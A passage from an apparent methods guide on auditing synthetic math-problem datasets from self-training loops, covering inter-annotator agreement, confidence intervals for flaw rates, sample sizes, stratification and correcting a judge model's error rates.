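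The choice of problems can also limit what a check reveals. In *Code2Math*, a postgraduate mathematics student judged 126 of 127 generated problems valid, but GPT-5.2 had already accepted all 127. The result shows that the model rarely accepted a bad problem, by this student's judgment, but not how often it rejected good ones.

### Two annotators and an adjudicator

A single auditor's mistakes are hard to detect, so two people should label every item without consulting each other. Raw agreement between them can be misleading, because two people who each call most items sound will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *PaperArena* (2025) defines it,

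κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed share of items on which the annotators agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Researchers usually read values above 0.8 as near-perfect.

Suppose two annotators label 100 problems as sound or flawed, with a sound problem being a valid question with a correct answer.

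| | Second annotator: sound | Second annotator: flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: sound | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| First annotator: flawed | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The two people agree on 80 of 100 problems, so pₒ = 0.80. The probability that both say "sound" by chance is 0.75 × 0.75, and the probability that both say "flawed" by chance is 0.25 × 0.25, which gives pₑ = 0.625. Kappa is then 0.175/0.375, or about 0.47, which is modest given 80% agreement.

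Kappa is difficult to interpret when almost every item has the same label. In an audit of Korean speech benchmarks, *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports high observed agreement on whether items were answerable but a kappa of only 0.147, because over 90% of the items were answerable. The R1 check is the extreme case because R1 had given all 128 problems the same verdict, so chance agreement equals observed agreement and kappa is 0 however careful the students were. An audit should publish the full table of counts so that readers can calculate any measure they prefer.

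A low kappa can also mean that the rubric is too vague. For *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), five experts decided which mathematics problems to include in a benchmark, and their kappa was 0.164. Deciding whether to include a problem depends more on taste than deciding whether it has exactly one answer. Annotators can use a trial batch of 20 or 30 items to find vague parts of the rubric and write rules for them before the audit begins.

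After both annotators have finished, a third person, the adjudicator, settles their disagreements. The adjudicator should solve the problem before reading either annotator's reasons, for the same reason that the annotators don't see the label. The agreement figure must come from the labels the annotators gave before any discussion. Xu and colleagues had two annotators check 60 synthetic problems. The annotators could see the stored answers and reasoning, and they resolved discrepancies together. Nearly 90% of the problems passed, but without a record of the initial labels, readers can't tell how often the annotators disagreed.

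Adjudication doesn't resolve every disagreement between experts. In *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025), two expert mathematics teachers rated 150 items of student work and initially agreed on about 76%. Adding a third rater led to consensus on nearly all the rest, but on 10 to 20 items experts could still reasonably disagree about what was correct.

### Counting the unresolved items

Suppose the adjudicator takes the 20 disagreements in the table and finds that 5 are sound, 3 are flawed and 12 can't be settled. The audit then has 70 sound items, 18 flawed and 12 unresolved. If all the unresolved items are in fact sound, the flawed rate in the sample is 18%. If they are all flawed, it is 30%. The true rate for these 100 items lies somewhere between, provided the settled labels are right. With f flawed and u unresolved items among n, the bounds are

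f/n and (f + u)/n

and the distance between them is u/n. This uncertainty is separate from sampling error, which concerns how well the 100 items represent the whole pool.

Dropping the unresolved items would give a single figure, 18/88 or 20.5%, but it would assume that those items are flawed as often as the others. They probably aren't typical, because auditors get stuck on problems that are unusually hard or strangely worded. Counting every unresolved item as flawed would give an upper bound rather than an estimate.

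When auditors can't fully resolve an item, they can often still settle part of it, such as whether the question is valid. Suppose an audit of 100 items finds 11 invalid questions and 7 label errors, and leaves 12 items unresolved. If the auditors are sure that 8 of those 12 questions are valid but can't determine the answers, only 4 questions are of uncertain validity. The share of invalid questions is then between 11% and 15%, while the share of all flawed items is between 18% and 30%.

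The audit by Li and colleagues can be read the same way. GPT-5.6-Sol did most of the labeling, and people reviewed only the cases that the process flagged. Of 2,300 sampled questions, 923 were labeled valid and 1,317 invalid, while annotation and review removed the other 60. The invalid share is therefore between 57% and 60%, though the lower bound could be somewhat lower because the invalid group may include questions the model could not judge.

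The range of possible flaw rates widens as problems get harder, because auditors need a full solution to certify most problems as sound. For example, auditors might check two pools of 100 problems and find that a fifth of the problems they can settle in each pool are flawed. If they settle 95 in the easier pool and find 19 flawed, the pool's flaw rate is between 19% and 24%. If they settle only 60 in the harder pool and find 12 flawed, the rate is between 12% and 52%.

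Work on difficult material suggests this is a practical concern. In *IMProofBench* (2025), graders of research-level proofs gave the same score on a four-point scale in only 56.2% of comparisons (kappa 0.40). Zhai and colleagues checked the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models and, for repairs, two independent teams, but still left 689 as uncertain. Their reasons included unresolved disagreement between experts and a lack of the necessary specialists.

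Mathematics had far fewer uncertain answers than most subjects in that project. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first round of checks, reviewers left only about 4% of the answers as uncertain, compared with roughly two-thirds or more in physics and engineering. Strong auditors with enough time can therefore keep the range narrow even for hard mathematics. A mathematics graduate may be enough to judge problems written by a 4-billion-parameter questioner. *Code2Math* used a postdoctoral mathematician as an additional reviewer for 35 problems derived from olympiad questions.

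After recording their blind judgment, auditors who can't solve a problem can still test whether the stored answer satisfies every condition. A single failure proves that the item is flawed. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because another answer might also satisfy the conditions.

The widening range matters most when a questioner is learning to write harder problems. Suppose an early round has 18 flawed and 4 unresolved problems out of 100, and a later round has 16 flawed and 20 unresolved out of 100. The number of proven flaws has fallen, but the possible flaw rate is 18% to 22% in the early round and 16% to 36% in the later one, so the later problems could be slightly better or much worse.

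## Estimating the share of flawed problems from a small sample

Auditors can check a few hundred problems by hand, but a generated pool may contain thousands, so they check a sample. The result applies to the rest of the pool only if they chose the right pool and drew the sample from it at random.

### Which pool to sample

Each round of a loop like R-Zero produces a raw pool of everything the questioner writes and a filtered pool of the questions that pass the consistency filter. A sample of the raw pool shows how well the questioner writes, while a sample of the filtered pool shows what the solver will learn from. The share of valid questions can differ a good deal between the two. In the fifth round of the R-Zero run that Li and colleagues examined, GPT-5.6-Sol found a smaller share of valid questions in the filtered pool than in the raw one, so an auditor who had checked only the raw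 pool would have overestimated the quality of the training data.

To evaluate the filter, an auditor needs samples of both the questions it kept and the ones it rejected. Otherwise, a low flaw rate among the kept questions could mean either that the filter works or that the questioner rarely makes mistakes.

### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every item in the pool has the same chance of selection. The auditor numbers the items, has a program pick n of them without repeats, and records the random seed so that others can reproduce the list. The first hundred items in a file are a poor substitute, because a generator may have written them in one batch or a script may have sorted them. The auditor should finalize the list before checking begins, because replacing difficult problems with easier ones would remove the items that are hardest to certify. A problem that nobody can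 settle stays in the sample as unresolved.

The number of flawed items in such a sample follows the binomial distribution if the pool is large. NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, applies the same model to defective products in a factory lot. Pool size makes little difference. A sample of 400 from a pool of 8,000 has a margin of error only about 2.5% smaller than a sample of the same size from an unlimited pool. The E2334 standard from ASTM (2023), an industrial standards body, includes exact methods for small lots, where size matters more.

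#### Duplicates

Questioners generate many versions of the same problem. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol group 200 questions from R-Zero's fifth filtered pool by their underlying mathematical task, and the three largest groups contained 59.5% of the sample. Removing duplicates by wording would miss most of this repetition. R-Zero's own repetition penalty, which compares wording, had split the largest group into 22 clusters.

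Near-duplicates don't invalidate a simple random sample. If variants of three questions make up 60% of the pool, they will make up roughly 60% of the sample, and the estimate will still be right for the pool. Removing them before sampling changes what the auditor is estimating. Suppose a pool of 1,000 questions contains 400 versions of one contradictory question and 600 unrelated questions, 60 of them flawed. The flaw rate is 460/1,000, or 46%, but if the auditor keeps only one version of the repeated question, it is 61/601, or about 10%. The solver will train on all 1,000 questions, so 46% is the relevant figure for training, while 10% better describes the variety of mistakes the questioner makes.

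Published figures don't always refer to the same set of problems. Li and colleagues removed duplicates within and between rounds, then took equal numbers of questions from each round, to build the set they used to teach a solver to recognize flaws. The share of invalid questions in that set is therefore not an estimate of the share in everything R-Zero's solver trained on.

Repetition does cause trouble when the auditor samples whole families of questions. Suppose a teacher model wrote five variants of each seed problem, and the auditor picks 20 seeds at random and checks all their variants. Variants of one seed tend to be sound or flawed together, so these 100 items carry less information than 100 separate draws. With m items per family and a correlation c between the verdicts within a family, the effective sample size is

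n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

For m = 5 and c = 0.5, this gives 100/3, or about 33. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated grouped data of this kind in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They found that the usual correction for grouping still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model that included the groups was reliable. Drawing individual items at random avoids the problem.

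### From a count to an interval

If auditors find f flawed problems in a sample of n, the true rate in the pool is probably near r = f/n. A confidence interval gives a range for the true rate. A method for 95% intervals should produce a range that contains the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

The textbook formula is

r ± 1.96·√(r(1 − r)/n)

The standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion relies on a normal approximation that is poor for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. If 27 of 30 questions are valid, the formula gives a range of 79% to 101%. If all 30 are valid, it gives exactly 100% with no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues tested the formula on thousands of simulated datasets with known true rates. At a sample size of 100, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with smaller samples they contained it less often.

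The Wilson interval fixes most of this with a slightly longer formula. Writing z for 1.96, its limits are

(r + z²/2n ± z·√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The extra terms pull the center of the interval toward one half, strongly in small samples and hardly at all in large ones, and the limits always stay between 0 and 1. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends the Wilson interval for small samples, along with a Bayesian alternative called the Jeffreys interval. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend the Wilson interval. In Python, the SciPy library calculates it with `binomtest(27, 30).proportion_ci(method="wilson")`.

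The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a sample would contain f or fewer flawed items only 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which a sample would contain f or more only 2.5% of the time. NIST's *Confidence intervals* works through a sample of 20 products with 4 defects, using 5% in place of 2.5% to get a 90% interval, and gets limits of about 7% and 40%. Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least as often as their stated confidence level, but they are usually wider than necessary, so they suit an auditor who would rather overstate the uncertainty than understate it.

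When a sample of n items contains no flawed ones, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/n for the true rate of flaws. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no flaws in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The table shows the intervals when 10% of the sample is flawed, and the rule of three when none of it is.

| Sample size | Flawed | Wilson, 95% | Clopper–Pearson, 95% | Upper limit if none are flawed |
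|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2.8% to 30.1% | 1.2% to 31.7% | 15% |
| 50 | 5 | 4.3% to 21.4% | 3.3% to 21.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5% to 17.4% | 4.9% to 17.6% | 3% |
| 200 | 20 | 6.6% to 14.9% | 6.2% to 15.0% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 40 | 7.4% to 13.3% | 7.2% to 13.4% | 0.75% |

The last column gives a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A two-sided Wilson interval for 0 flawed items in 100 has a slightly higher upper limit, 3.7%.

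#### A human check of about 30 problems

If 27 of 30 problems pass an audit, r is 0.9 and z²/n is 0.128. The numerator of the Wilson formula is 0.964 ± 0.125 and the denominator is 1.128, which gives a range of about 74% to 97%. The Clopper–Pearson range is 73% to 98%. The flawed share of the pool could therefore be anywhere from a few percent to about a quarter.

Xu and colleagues had humans check a sample of about this size, and nearly 90% of the problems passed. They describe sampling "30 instances from both" of their benchmarks, which could mean 30 from each or 30 in total. If it means 30 from each, and 54 of the 60 problems passed, the Wilson interval for the pass rate is 80% to 95%. If it means 30 in total, the interval is the one just calculated. Either result is compatible with a flaw rate of 5% or 20%.

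The human check is also weak evidence of how often the generator itself made mistakes, because the problems had already passed several automatic filters. One of these, a review by GPT-4o, had discarded about 42% of the results generated from competition problems and 21% of those generated from grade-school problems. The check is limited further because its problems came from a 6,100-problem test benchmark, not from the 39,000 examples that Xu and colleagues used for training.

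#### Adding the unresolved items

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. When some items remain unresolved, the auditor can calculate one interval counting them all as sound and another counting them all as flawed, then report the range from the lower limit of the first to the upper limit of the second. In the earlier example, 18 of 100 items were flawed and 12 were unresolved. The Wilson interval for 18 in 100 starts at 12%, and the interval for 30 in 100 ends at 40%. The range for the pool is therefore 12% to 40%, compared with 18% to 30% for the sample alone.

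### How many problems to check

Solving the textbook formula for n gives the sample size for a chosen margin of error d:

n = 1.96²·r(1 − r)/d²

The auditor doesn't know r in advance, but r(1 − r) is largest when r is one half, so using that value is always safe. A margin of 10 percentage points then requires 97 problems, and halving the margin to 5 points roughly quadruples the number to 385. If two annotators check each problem independently and each takes 15 minutes, 97 problems take about 49 hours of annotator time and 385 take about 193.

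A rough estimate of the flaw rate can reduce the sample size needed. If the auditor is confident that about 10% of the pool is flawed, 139 items are enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. A pilot of 20 or 30 items, such as the trial batch used to refine the rubric, can provide this estimate, though the auditor should then draw new items for the main sample.

### Stratifying by answer consistency

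An auditor can sometimes learn more from the same number of checks by dividing the pool into groups, called strata, and sampling each one separately. In a self-training loop, answer consistency is a natural way to divide the pool because it is related to validity and the loop has already calculated it for every question. The auditor can also divide the pool by difficulty, measured for example by the number of steps in the solution. This helps because very long problems are often scarce, and a simple random sample might contain only two or three of them.

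Suppose a questioner has written 8,000 questions, and the filter keeps those in the middle band of consistency. The auditor checks 50 from each band.

| Answer consistency | Questions in pool | Share of pool | Checked | Flawed | Flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the filter's band | 1,000 | 12.5% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Within the band | 3,000 | 37.5% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Above the band | 4,000 | 50% | 50 | 4 | 8% |

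The sample contains 64 flawed items out of 150, or 43%, but this isn't an estimate for the pool, because low-consistency questions make up a third of the sample and only an eighth of the pool. The auditor has to weight each rate by its stratum's share of the pool:

0.125 × 0.80 + 0.375 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.29

The estimate for the raw pool is therefore 29%. Its variance is the sum over the strata of W²·r(1 − r)/n, where W is the stratum's share of the pool and r and n are its flaw rate and sample size. This comes to about 0.00109. A simple random sample would need about 188 items to achieve the same variance, so the 150 stratified checks have an effective sample size of about 188. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* extends the Wilson interval to such designs by using the effective sample size in place of n. With an estimate of 29% and an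 effective sample size of 188, the interval is 23% to 36%.

The gain in precision is modest. The bigger advantage is that one audit gives flaw rates for both pools, since the middle row is the filtered pool. Its flaw rate is 40%, with a Wilson interval of 28% to 54%. An auditor who cares mainly about the training data should put more of the checks in that row. The auditor must define the strata before checking any problems.

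### An audit of a dataset labeled entirely wrong

The audit in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) shows both the strength and the weakness of a small sample. It examined a dataset whose reference answers were all supposed to be wrong, so a correct answer counted as a defect. Shao and colleagues had built the dataset from incorrect answers that the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to existing mathematics problems. They used it to argue that a model can improve even when it trains on wrong answers, which Zhu and Kang dispute.

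Zhu and Kang began with a random pilot of 20 problems and found that 8 of the supposedly wrong labels were correct. In some cases the original dataset had stored only one of several valid answers, and in others the matching program had missed an equivalent form.

The Wilson interval for 8 in 20 runs from 22% to 61%. This range is wide, but it was enough to show that the dataset did not match its description. If only 1% of the labels had been right, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more right labels about once in 90 billion tries.

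They then checked the whole dataset with a pipeline of models, programs and people:

1. GPT-5 Pro received each problem with its original answer and listed every correct answer it could find.
2. Math-Verify, a program that tests whether two expressions are equal, compared the supposedly wrong label with that list.
3. GPT-5 reviewed the labels that still appeared wrong, looking for right answers in unusual forms.
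4. People inspected a random sample of 100 of its judgments. When they found mistakes, they added the error patterns to GPT-5's instructions, ran the review again and drew a new sample.

After two rounds of refinement, the judge made no mistakes on the final sample of 100, and Zhu and Kang concluded with 95% confidence that its error rate was below 3%. This bound comes from the rule of three, 3/n. The final sample had to be new because the earlier ones had shaped the instructions and would have made the judge look more accurate than it was.

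The pipeline removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems, so the original had about 15,270. Incomplete lists of correct answers affected 9.0% of the original dataset, and failures to recognize equivalent answers accounted for most of the other removals.

#### Why the pilot and the full check disagree

The pilot rate of 40% is more than twice the final 16.4%. If 16.4% were the true rate, a sample of 20 would contain 3.3 right labels on average. The probability of 8 or more is

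Σ C(20, k) · 0.164ᵏ · 0.836²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 8 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 20. This comes to about 1%. The two results could therefore both be accurate, but only if the pilot was unusually unlucky.

The pipeline may also have missed some right labels. If the 100 cases in the final check represent the problems the pipeline kept, and people solved each one from scratch, then at most 3% of the kept labels would be right, and the true rate of right labels in the original dataset would be no higher than about 19%. Even at that rate, a sample of 20 would have only about a 2% chance of containing eight right labels. But the check was meant to test GPT-5's comparisons, so the reviewers may have compared each label only with GPT-5 Pro's list. If so, they could have missed right answers absent from the list, and the true rate could be well above 19%.

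Mistakes in the opposite direction would make the puzzle worse. GPT-5 Pro may have added wrong answers to some lists, which would have made the pipeline remove labels that were wrong. Zhu and Kang accept this risk because they wanted a dataset with no right labels, and losing a few usable problems did no harm. But the risk means that 16.4% is not the strict minimum they say it is.

Selective reporting often explains high pilot figures, since researchers are more likely to pursue and publish striking results. That explanation is less convincing here, because even 3 right labels in 20 would have been surprising in a dataset that was supposed to have none. A mix of bad luck and missed labels seems most likely. Human auditors could check this by solving a new random sample of 100 problems from the original dataset without seeing GPT-5 Pro's lists. If they found 16 right labels, the Wilson interval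 would be 10% to 24%, and if they found 40, it would be 31% to 50%.

Zhu and Kang also audited training data for turning questions into database queries, this time with human checkers. One person proposed corrections to each of 600 randomly chosen examples, and another verified them. They found errors in 372 examples, or 62%, with a Wilson interval of 58% to 66%. The sample was 30 times larger than the pilot's, and the interval was about one-fifth as wide.

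### Comparing two rounds

To find out whether a questioner is getting worse, an auditor compares samples from two rounds. Suppose 10 of 100 items are flawed in the earlier round and 20 of 100 in the later one. The Wilson intervals are 5.5% to 17.4% and 13.3% to 28.9%. Rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, as these do, so the auditor needs an interval for the difference between them.

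A method by the statistician Robert Newcombe, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as more accurate than the normal approximation, builds this interval from the two Wilson intervals. Let r₁ and r₂ be the observed rates, with Wilson limits l₁ to u₁ and l₂ to u₂. The limits for the increase are

(r₂ − r₁) − √((r₂ − l₂)² + (u₁ − r₁)²) and (r₂ − r₁) + √((u₂ − r₂)² + (r₁ − l₁)²)

In the example, the increase is 10 points, with an interval from just above 0 to 19.9 points. This result is borderline, and whether it is significant at the 0.05 level depends on the test. The usual normal test gives a p-value of 0.048, while Fisher's exact test gives 0.073. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two pools are equally flawed. Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples and prefer a Bayesian calculation, which here gives a probability of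 about 97.5% that the later round is worse. An auditor should choose one method before seeing the data.

Li and colleagues sampled 200 raw questions per round and used GPT-5.6-Sol as the judge. In their R-Zero run, the validity rate fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, a drop of 37 points with an interval of 28 to 45. In R-Quest, the best and worst rounds between the fourth and the tenth differed by only 3 points, with an interval of −1 to 7, so there is no good evidence that the rate changed over those rounds.

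Samples of 100 are often too small to detect a change in the flaw rate between rounds. If the rate doubles from 10% to 20%, comparing two samples of 100 will detect the rise at the 5% level only about half the time. In an example from NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a manager who already knows that the old rate was 10% needs a sample of about 102 for a 90% chance of detecting such a rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An auditor who has to estimate both rates needs about 217 items from each round, or about 748 from each to detect a rise from 10% to 15%.

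The auditors' standards can also drift between rounds. If they check the early sample in March and the late one in June, they may have become stricter or more skilled, and the questioner will appear to have changed. Mixing the items from both rounds and hiding their origin prevents this. Repeating the test after every round adds another chance of a false alarm each time, so continuous monitoring requires methods designed for sequential audits.

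### Bad pools are easier to detect than clean ones are to certify

The table gives the probability that a random sample contains no flawed items at all.

| True flaw rate | Sample of 20 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.004% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% | Almost 0 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 67% |

A small sample is enough to identify a very bad pool. If 40% of the problems in a pool are flawed, a sample of 20 will nearly always include several flawed ones, and the auditor can reject the pool after a day's work without knowing the rate precisely. The auditor can conclude much less from a sample of 20 with no flawed problems, because it could come from a pool with a flaw rate of 0.1%, 1% or even 10%.

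To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of items are flawed, an auditor needs to check 299 items and find no flaws. Showing that fewer than 0.1% are flawed takes 2,995 checks. A pool with a true flaw rate of 0.5% meets the 1% standard but has only a 22% chance of passing the 299-item test. If the auditor decides in advance to allow one flaw, showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 473 checks.

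A margin of error of 5 percentage points is useful when 40% of problems are flawed but almost useless when 1% are. McGrath and Burke (2024) argue in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* that the margin of error for a rare event should be set relative to the event's rate. For a margin of half the rate, the textbook formula gives a sample size of 139 problems when 10% are flawed and 1,522 when 1% are.

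When few problems are flawed, the auditors' mistakes matter as much as sampling error. If they wrongly reject one sound problem in every hundred, a pool with no flawed problems will appear to have a flaw rate of 1%, however many problems they check. The ASTM standard allows for misclassification, but only when inspectors' error rates are reliably known.

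## Using a model as the judge and correcting for its errors

Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol to check 4,000 raw questions from R-Zero and R-Quest. Human checking would have taken 2,000 person-hours if two people had each spent 15 minutes on every question. Most published audits of synthetic problems also rely on a judge model.

Judge models also have mathematical ability that is hard to find in human reviewers. In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 79 problems from a new benchmark to five teams of five people, including olympiad medalists and PhD researchers. The teams had 4.5 hours and could not use AI. Together they solved 50.6% of the problems, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 60.8%. But models have been much worse at noticing that a problem is flawed than at solving sound ones.

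### Two kinds of error

A judge's sensitivity is the share of flawed items it flags. Its specificity is the share of sound items it clears, and its false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. Most tests of judges concern invalid questions rather than label errors.

A single accuracy figure can hide a large bias. In *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers* (Rahman, Ye and colleagues, 2024), two PhD-level reviewers read GPT-4 Turbo's answers to 363 unsolvable problems and found that it had noticed the flaw in 17.4% of cases. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then judged the same answers using the same short prompt. They agreed with the reviewers at similar rates, 88% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o. However, GPT-4's mistakes mostly canceled out, giving an estimate of 19.8%, while nearly all of GPT-4o's mistakes lowered its estimate, which was only 4.7%.

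A judge's accuracy also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers it checks. *MathClean* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, February 2025 version; later retitled *MathDebugger*) asked models to check answers to valid questions. On the easier set, the best model scored 82.4%, but a judge that approved everything would have scored 79.6%, because 637 of the 800 answers were right.

### A filter that rejected sound problems

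*FLAMES* (Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues, August 2025) measured a solvability filter's false alarms by running it on MATH-500, a set of 500 human-written competition problems. The filter discards any problem that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, judges unsolvable.

| Difficulty level | Problems | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 43 | 6 | 14% |
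| 2 | 90 | 15 | 17% |
| 3 | 105 | 24 | 23% |
| 4 | 128 | 40 | 31% |
| 5 (hardest) | 134 | 66 | 49% |
| All | 500 | 151 | 30.2% |

A few of the 500 problems may be flawed, so the actual false-alarm rate could be slightly lower. The trend matters more than the average because the filter rejected about half of the hardest problems, which are usually the ones developers generate synthetic data to get.

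Seegmiller and colleagues also tested whether the filter improves training. They started with 150,000 synthetic problems that another model had written by making existing problems more complex, and the filter kept 70,000. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter student model on worked solutions with supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. In a second comparison, they cut the filtered and unfiltered sets to 45,000 problems each so that size could not affect the result.

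| Training data | Problems | GSM8K (grade school) | MATH (competition) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 150,000 | 84.8 | 61.1 | 73.0 |
| Filtered | 70,000 | 84.1 | 58.2 | 71.2 |
| Unfiltered, cut to equal size | 45,000 | 83.4 | 55.8 | 69.6 |
| Filtered, cut to equal size | 45,000 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 69.4 |

The filter lowered the average by 1.8 points when it reduced the amount of data, and made almost no difference when the datasets were the same size. The problems it kept were therefore no more useful than a random selection. Either the filter removed few real flaws, or losing hard, sound problems offset the benefit of removing flawed ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody labeled the 150,000 problems by hand.

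### How many flaws judges catch

*MathClean* contains 2,000 valid questions and 2,000 flawed ones. Liang and colleagues tested 16 models on it in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate on questions derived from grade-school problems, at 76.3%, and o1-mini was the most accurate on those derived from competition problems, at 77.0%. Guessing would give 50%. Since the set is balanced, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

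One failure shows how a capable model can miss a contradiction. The question describes a convex quadrilateral ABCD with AB = 8, BC = 4, CD = DA = 10 and a 60° angle at D, and says that angle BAC is either 30° or 45°. Triangle CDA is equilateral, so AC = 10. By the law of cosines,

cos BAC = (8² + 10² − 4²)/(2 · 8 · 10) = 0.925

and the angle is about 22°, which contradicts the question. OpenAI's o1 correctly worked out that AC = 10 and that the side lengths fix the position of B. But it never calculated the angle, and it declared the conditions consistent.

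#### Trading missed flaws for false alarms

*Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides better data on the two error rates because its test questions came from models writing new problems in the ordinary way. At least two mathematics experts labeled each of the 2,147 questions and found 1,299 valid and 848 flawed. When simply asked whether each question was correct, DeepSeek-R1 caught 70% of the flawed questions and rejected 31% of the valid ones.

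The model then followed a pipeline called MathQ-Verify, which checks for stray instructions, language errors, impossible conditions, conflicts between conditions, and missing information. With this pipeline, DeepSeek-R1 caught 84% of the flaws, and its false-alarm rate stayed at 31%. o4-mini had a lower false-alarm rate (14%) and higher overall accuracy (79% against 75%), but it caught only 69% of the flaws.

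Combining several models changes the balance. The error rates below follow from the counts that Shen and colleagues published.

| Rule for accepting a question | Flaws caught | Valid questions rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 accepts it | 84% | 31% | 53 points |
| At least one of two models accepts it | 75% | 21% | 55 points |
| Both of two models accept it | 89% | 37% | 52 points |
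| At least two of three models accept it | 81% | 24% | 57 points |
| All of five models accept it | 94% | 49% | 44 points |

A developer who wants clean training data might choose a strict rule. For estimating a flaw rate, the difference in the last column matters more, and a two-thirds majority does best. The same trade-off appears with small models. After ten rounds of training, R-Quest's 4-billion-parameter solver caught 86% of the invalid questions in a held-out set of 297 labeled by GPT-5.6-Sol, but it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones.

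The definition of a flaw also varies between benchmarks. In Shen and colleagues' set, 119 of the 848 flawed questions have only language errors that leave the mathematics intact. A quarter of the flawed questions in *MathClean* are unrealistic, such as one in which a child completes 14.5 skips. A judge following the rubric for hand audits would accept many of these questions, and each would count as a miss on the benchmark.

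#### Verdicts under suggestion

In 2024, Rahman and colleagues built FaultyMath, a set of unsolvable problems, by asking GPT-4 to break 2,000 valid problems and explain why each altered problem had no solution. GPT-4 then tried to solve each one, read the explanation, and gave a final verdict on whether it was solvable. The researchers kept 635 problems that GPT-4 judged unsolvable after first missing the flaw. Two human annotators confirmed only 363 of these. The other 272, or 43%, were solvable.

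The explanation may have led GPT-4 to judge sound problems as flawed. Rahman and colleagues also found that hints strongly affect whether a model reports a flaw. Gemini 1.5 Pro detected 33% of the flaws in the final set without a hint, and 96% when the prompt said that the problem might be unsolvable. Every problem in the set was flawed, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the higher score doesn't show that the hint made Gemini a better judge. An auditor who changes the judge's prompt needs to measure both error rates again.

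#### Newer models and subtler flaws

The flawed questions in *Soohak*, published in May 2026, are harder to detect because nobody planted the flaws. Contributors, many of them professional mathematicians, submitted these 99 problems as sound, and reviewers rejected them as ill-posed. A model earned credit only for identifying the flaw, and each model had three attempts per question. GLM-5 had the highest average score at 49.5%, followed by gpt-oss-120b at 43.8%. GPT-5 scored 43.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.6%, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 2.7%.

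More computation did not help gpt-oss-120b diagnose flawed problems. When it reasoned for longer, the share of flawed problems it diagnosed at least once went from 60.6% to 55.6%, while the share of difficult sound problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 29.7%. These figures measure whether a model notices a flaw while trying to solve a problem, so a judge that looks for flaws would probably catch more. Developers have since released stronger models, but higher scores on sound problems are not evidence of higher sensitivity.

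### Correcting the flagged rate

An auditor who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. Let t be the true share of flawed items, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The judge flags a share Se of the flawed items and a share 1 − Sp of the sound ones, so the total share it flags is

q = t·Se + (1 − t)(1 − Sp)

Expanding the right side gives q = t(Se + Sp − 1) + 1 − Sp, and solving for t gives

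t = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a judge flags 45% of a pool. Its false-alarm rate is 30.2%, as in the MATH-500 test, so Sp = 0.698. *FLAMES* did not measure sensitivity, so assume that Se = 0.90. Then

t = (0.45 + 0.698 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.698 − 1) = 0.148/0.598 ≈ 0.25

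About 25% of the pool is flawed, a little over half the rate the judge reported. In a pool of 1,000 problems, the judge would flag about 223 of the 248 flawed ones and 227 of the 752 sound ones, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, equals sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. Dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator. If the 45% came from a random sample of 1,000 problems, its margin of error is about 3 points, and the corrected estimate has a margin of about 5. The false-alarm rate is also an estimate, with a Wilson interval of 26% to 34%. Varying it over that range moves the corrected rate from 29% to 19%, even if the assumed sensitivity is correct.

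The formula can also give a negative number when a judge flags fewer items than its false-alarm rate alone would produce. Sampling error can cause this in a clean pool. Otherwise, a negative result means the assumed error rates are wrong for the pool.

### Error rates from one pool may not fit another

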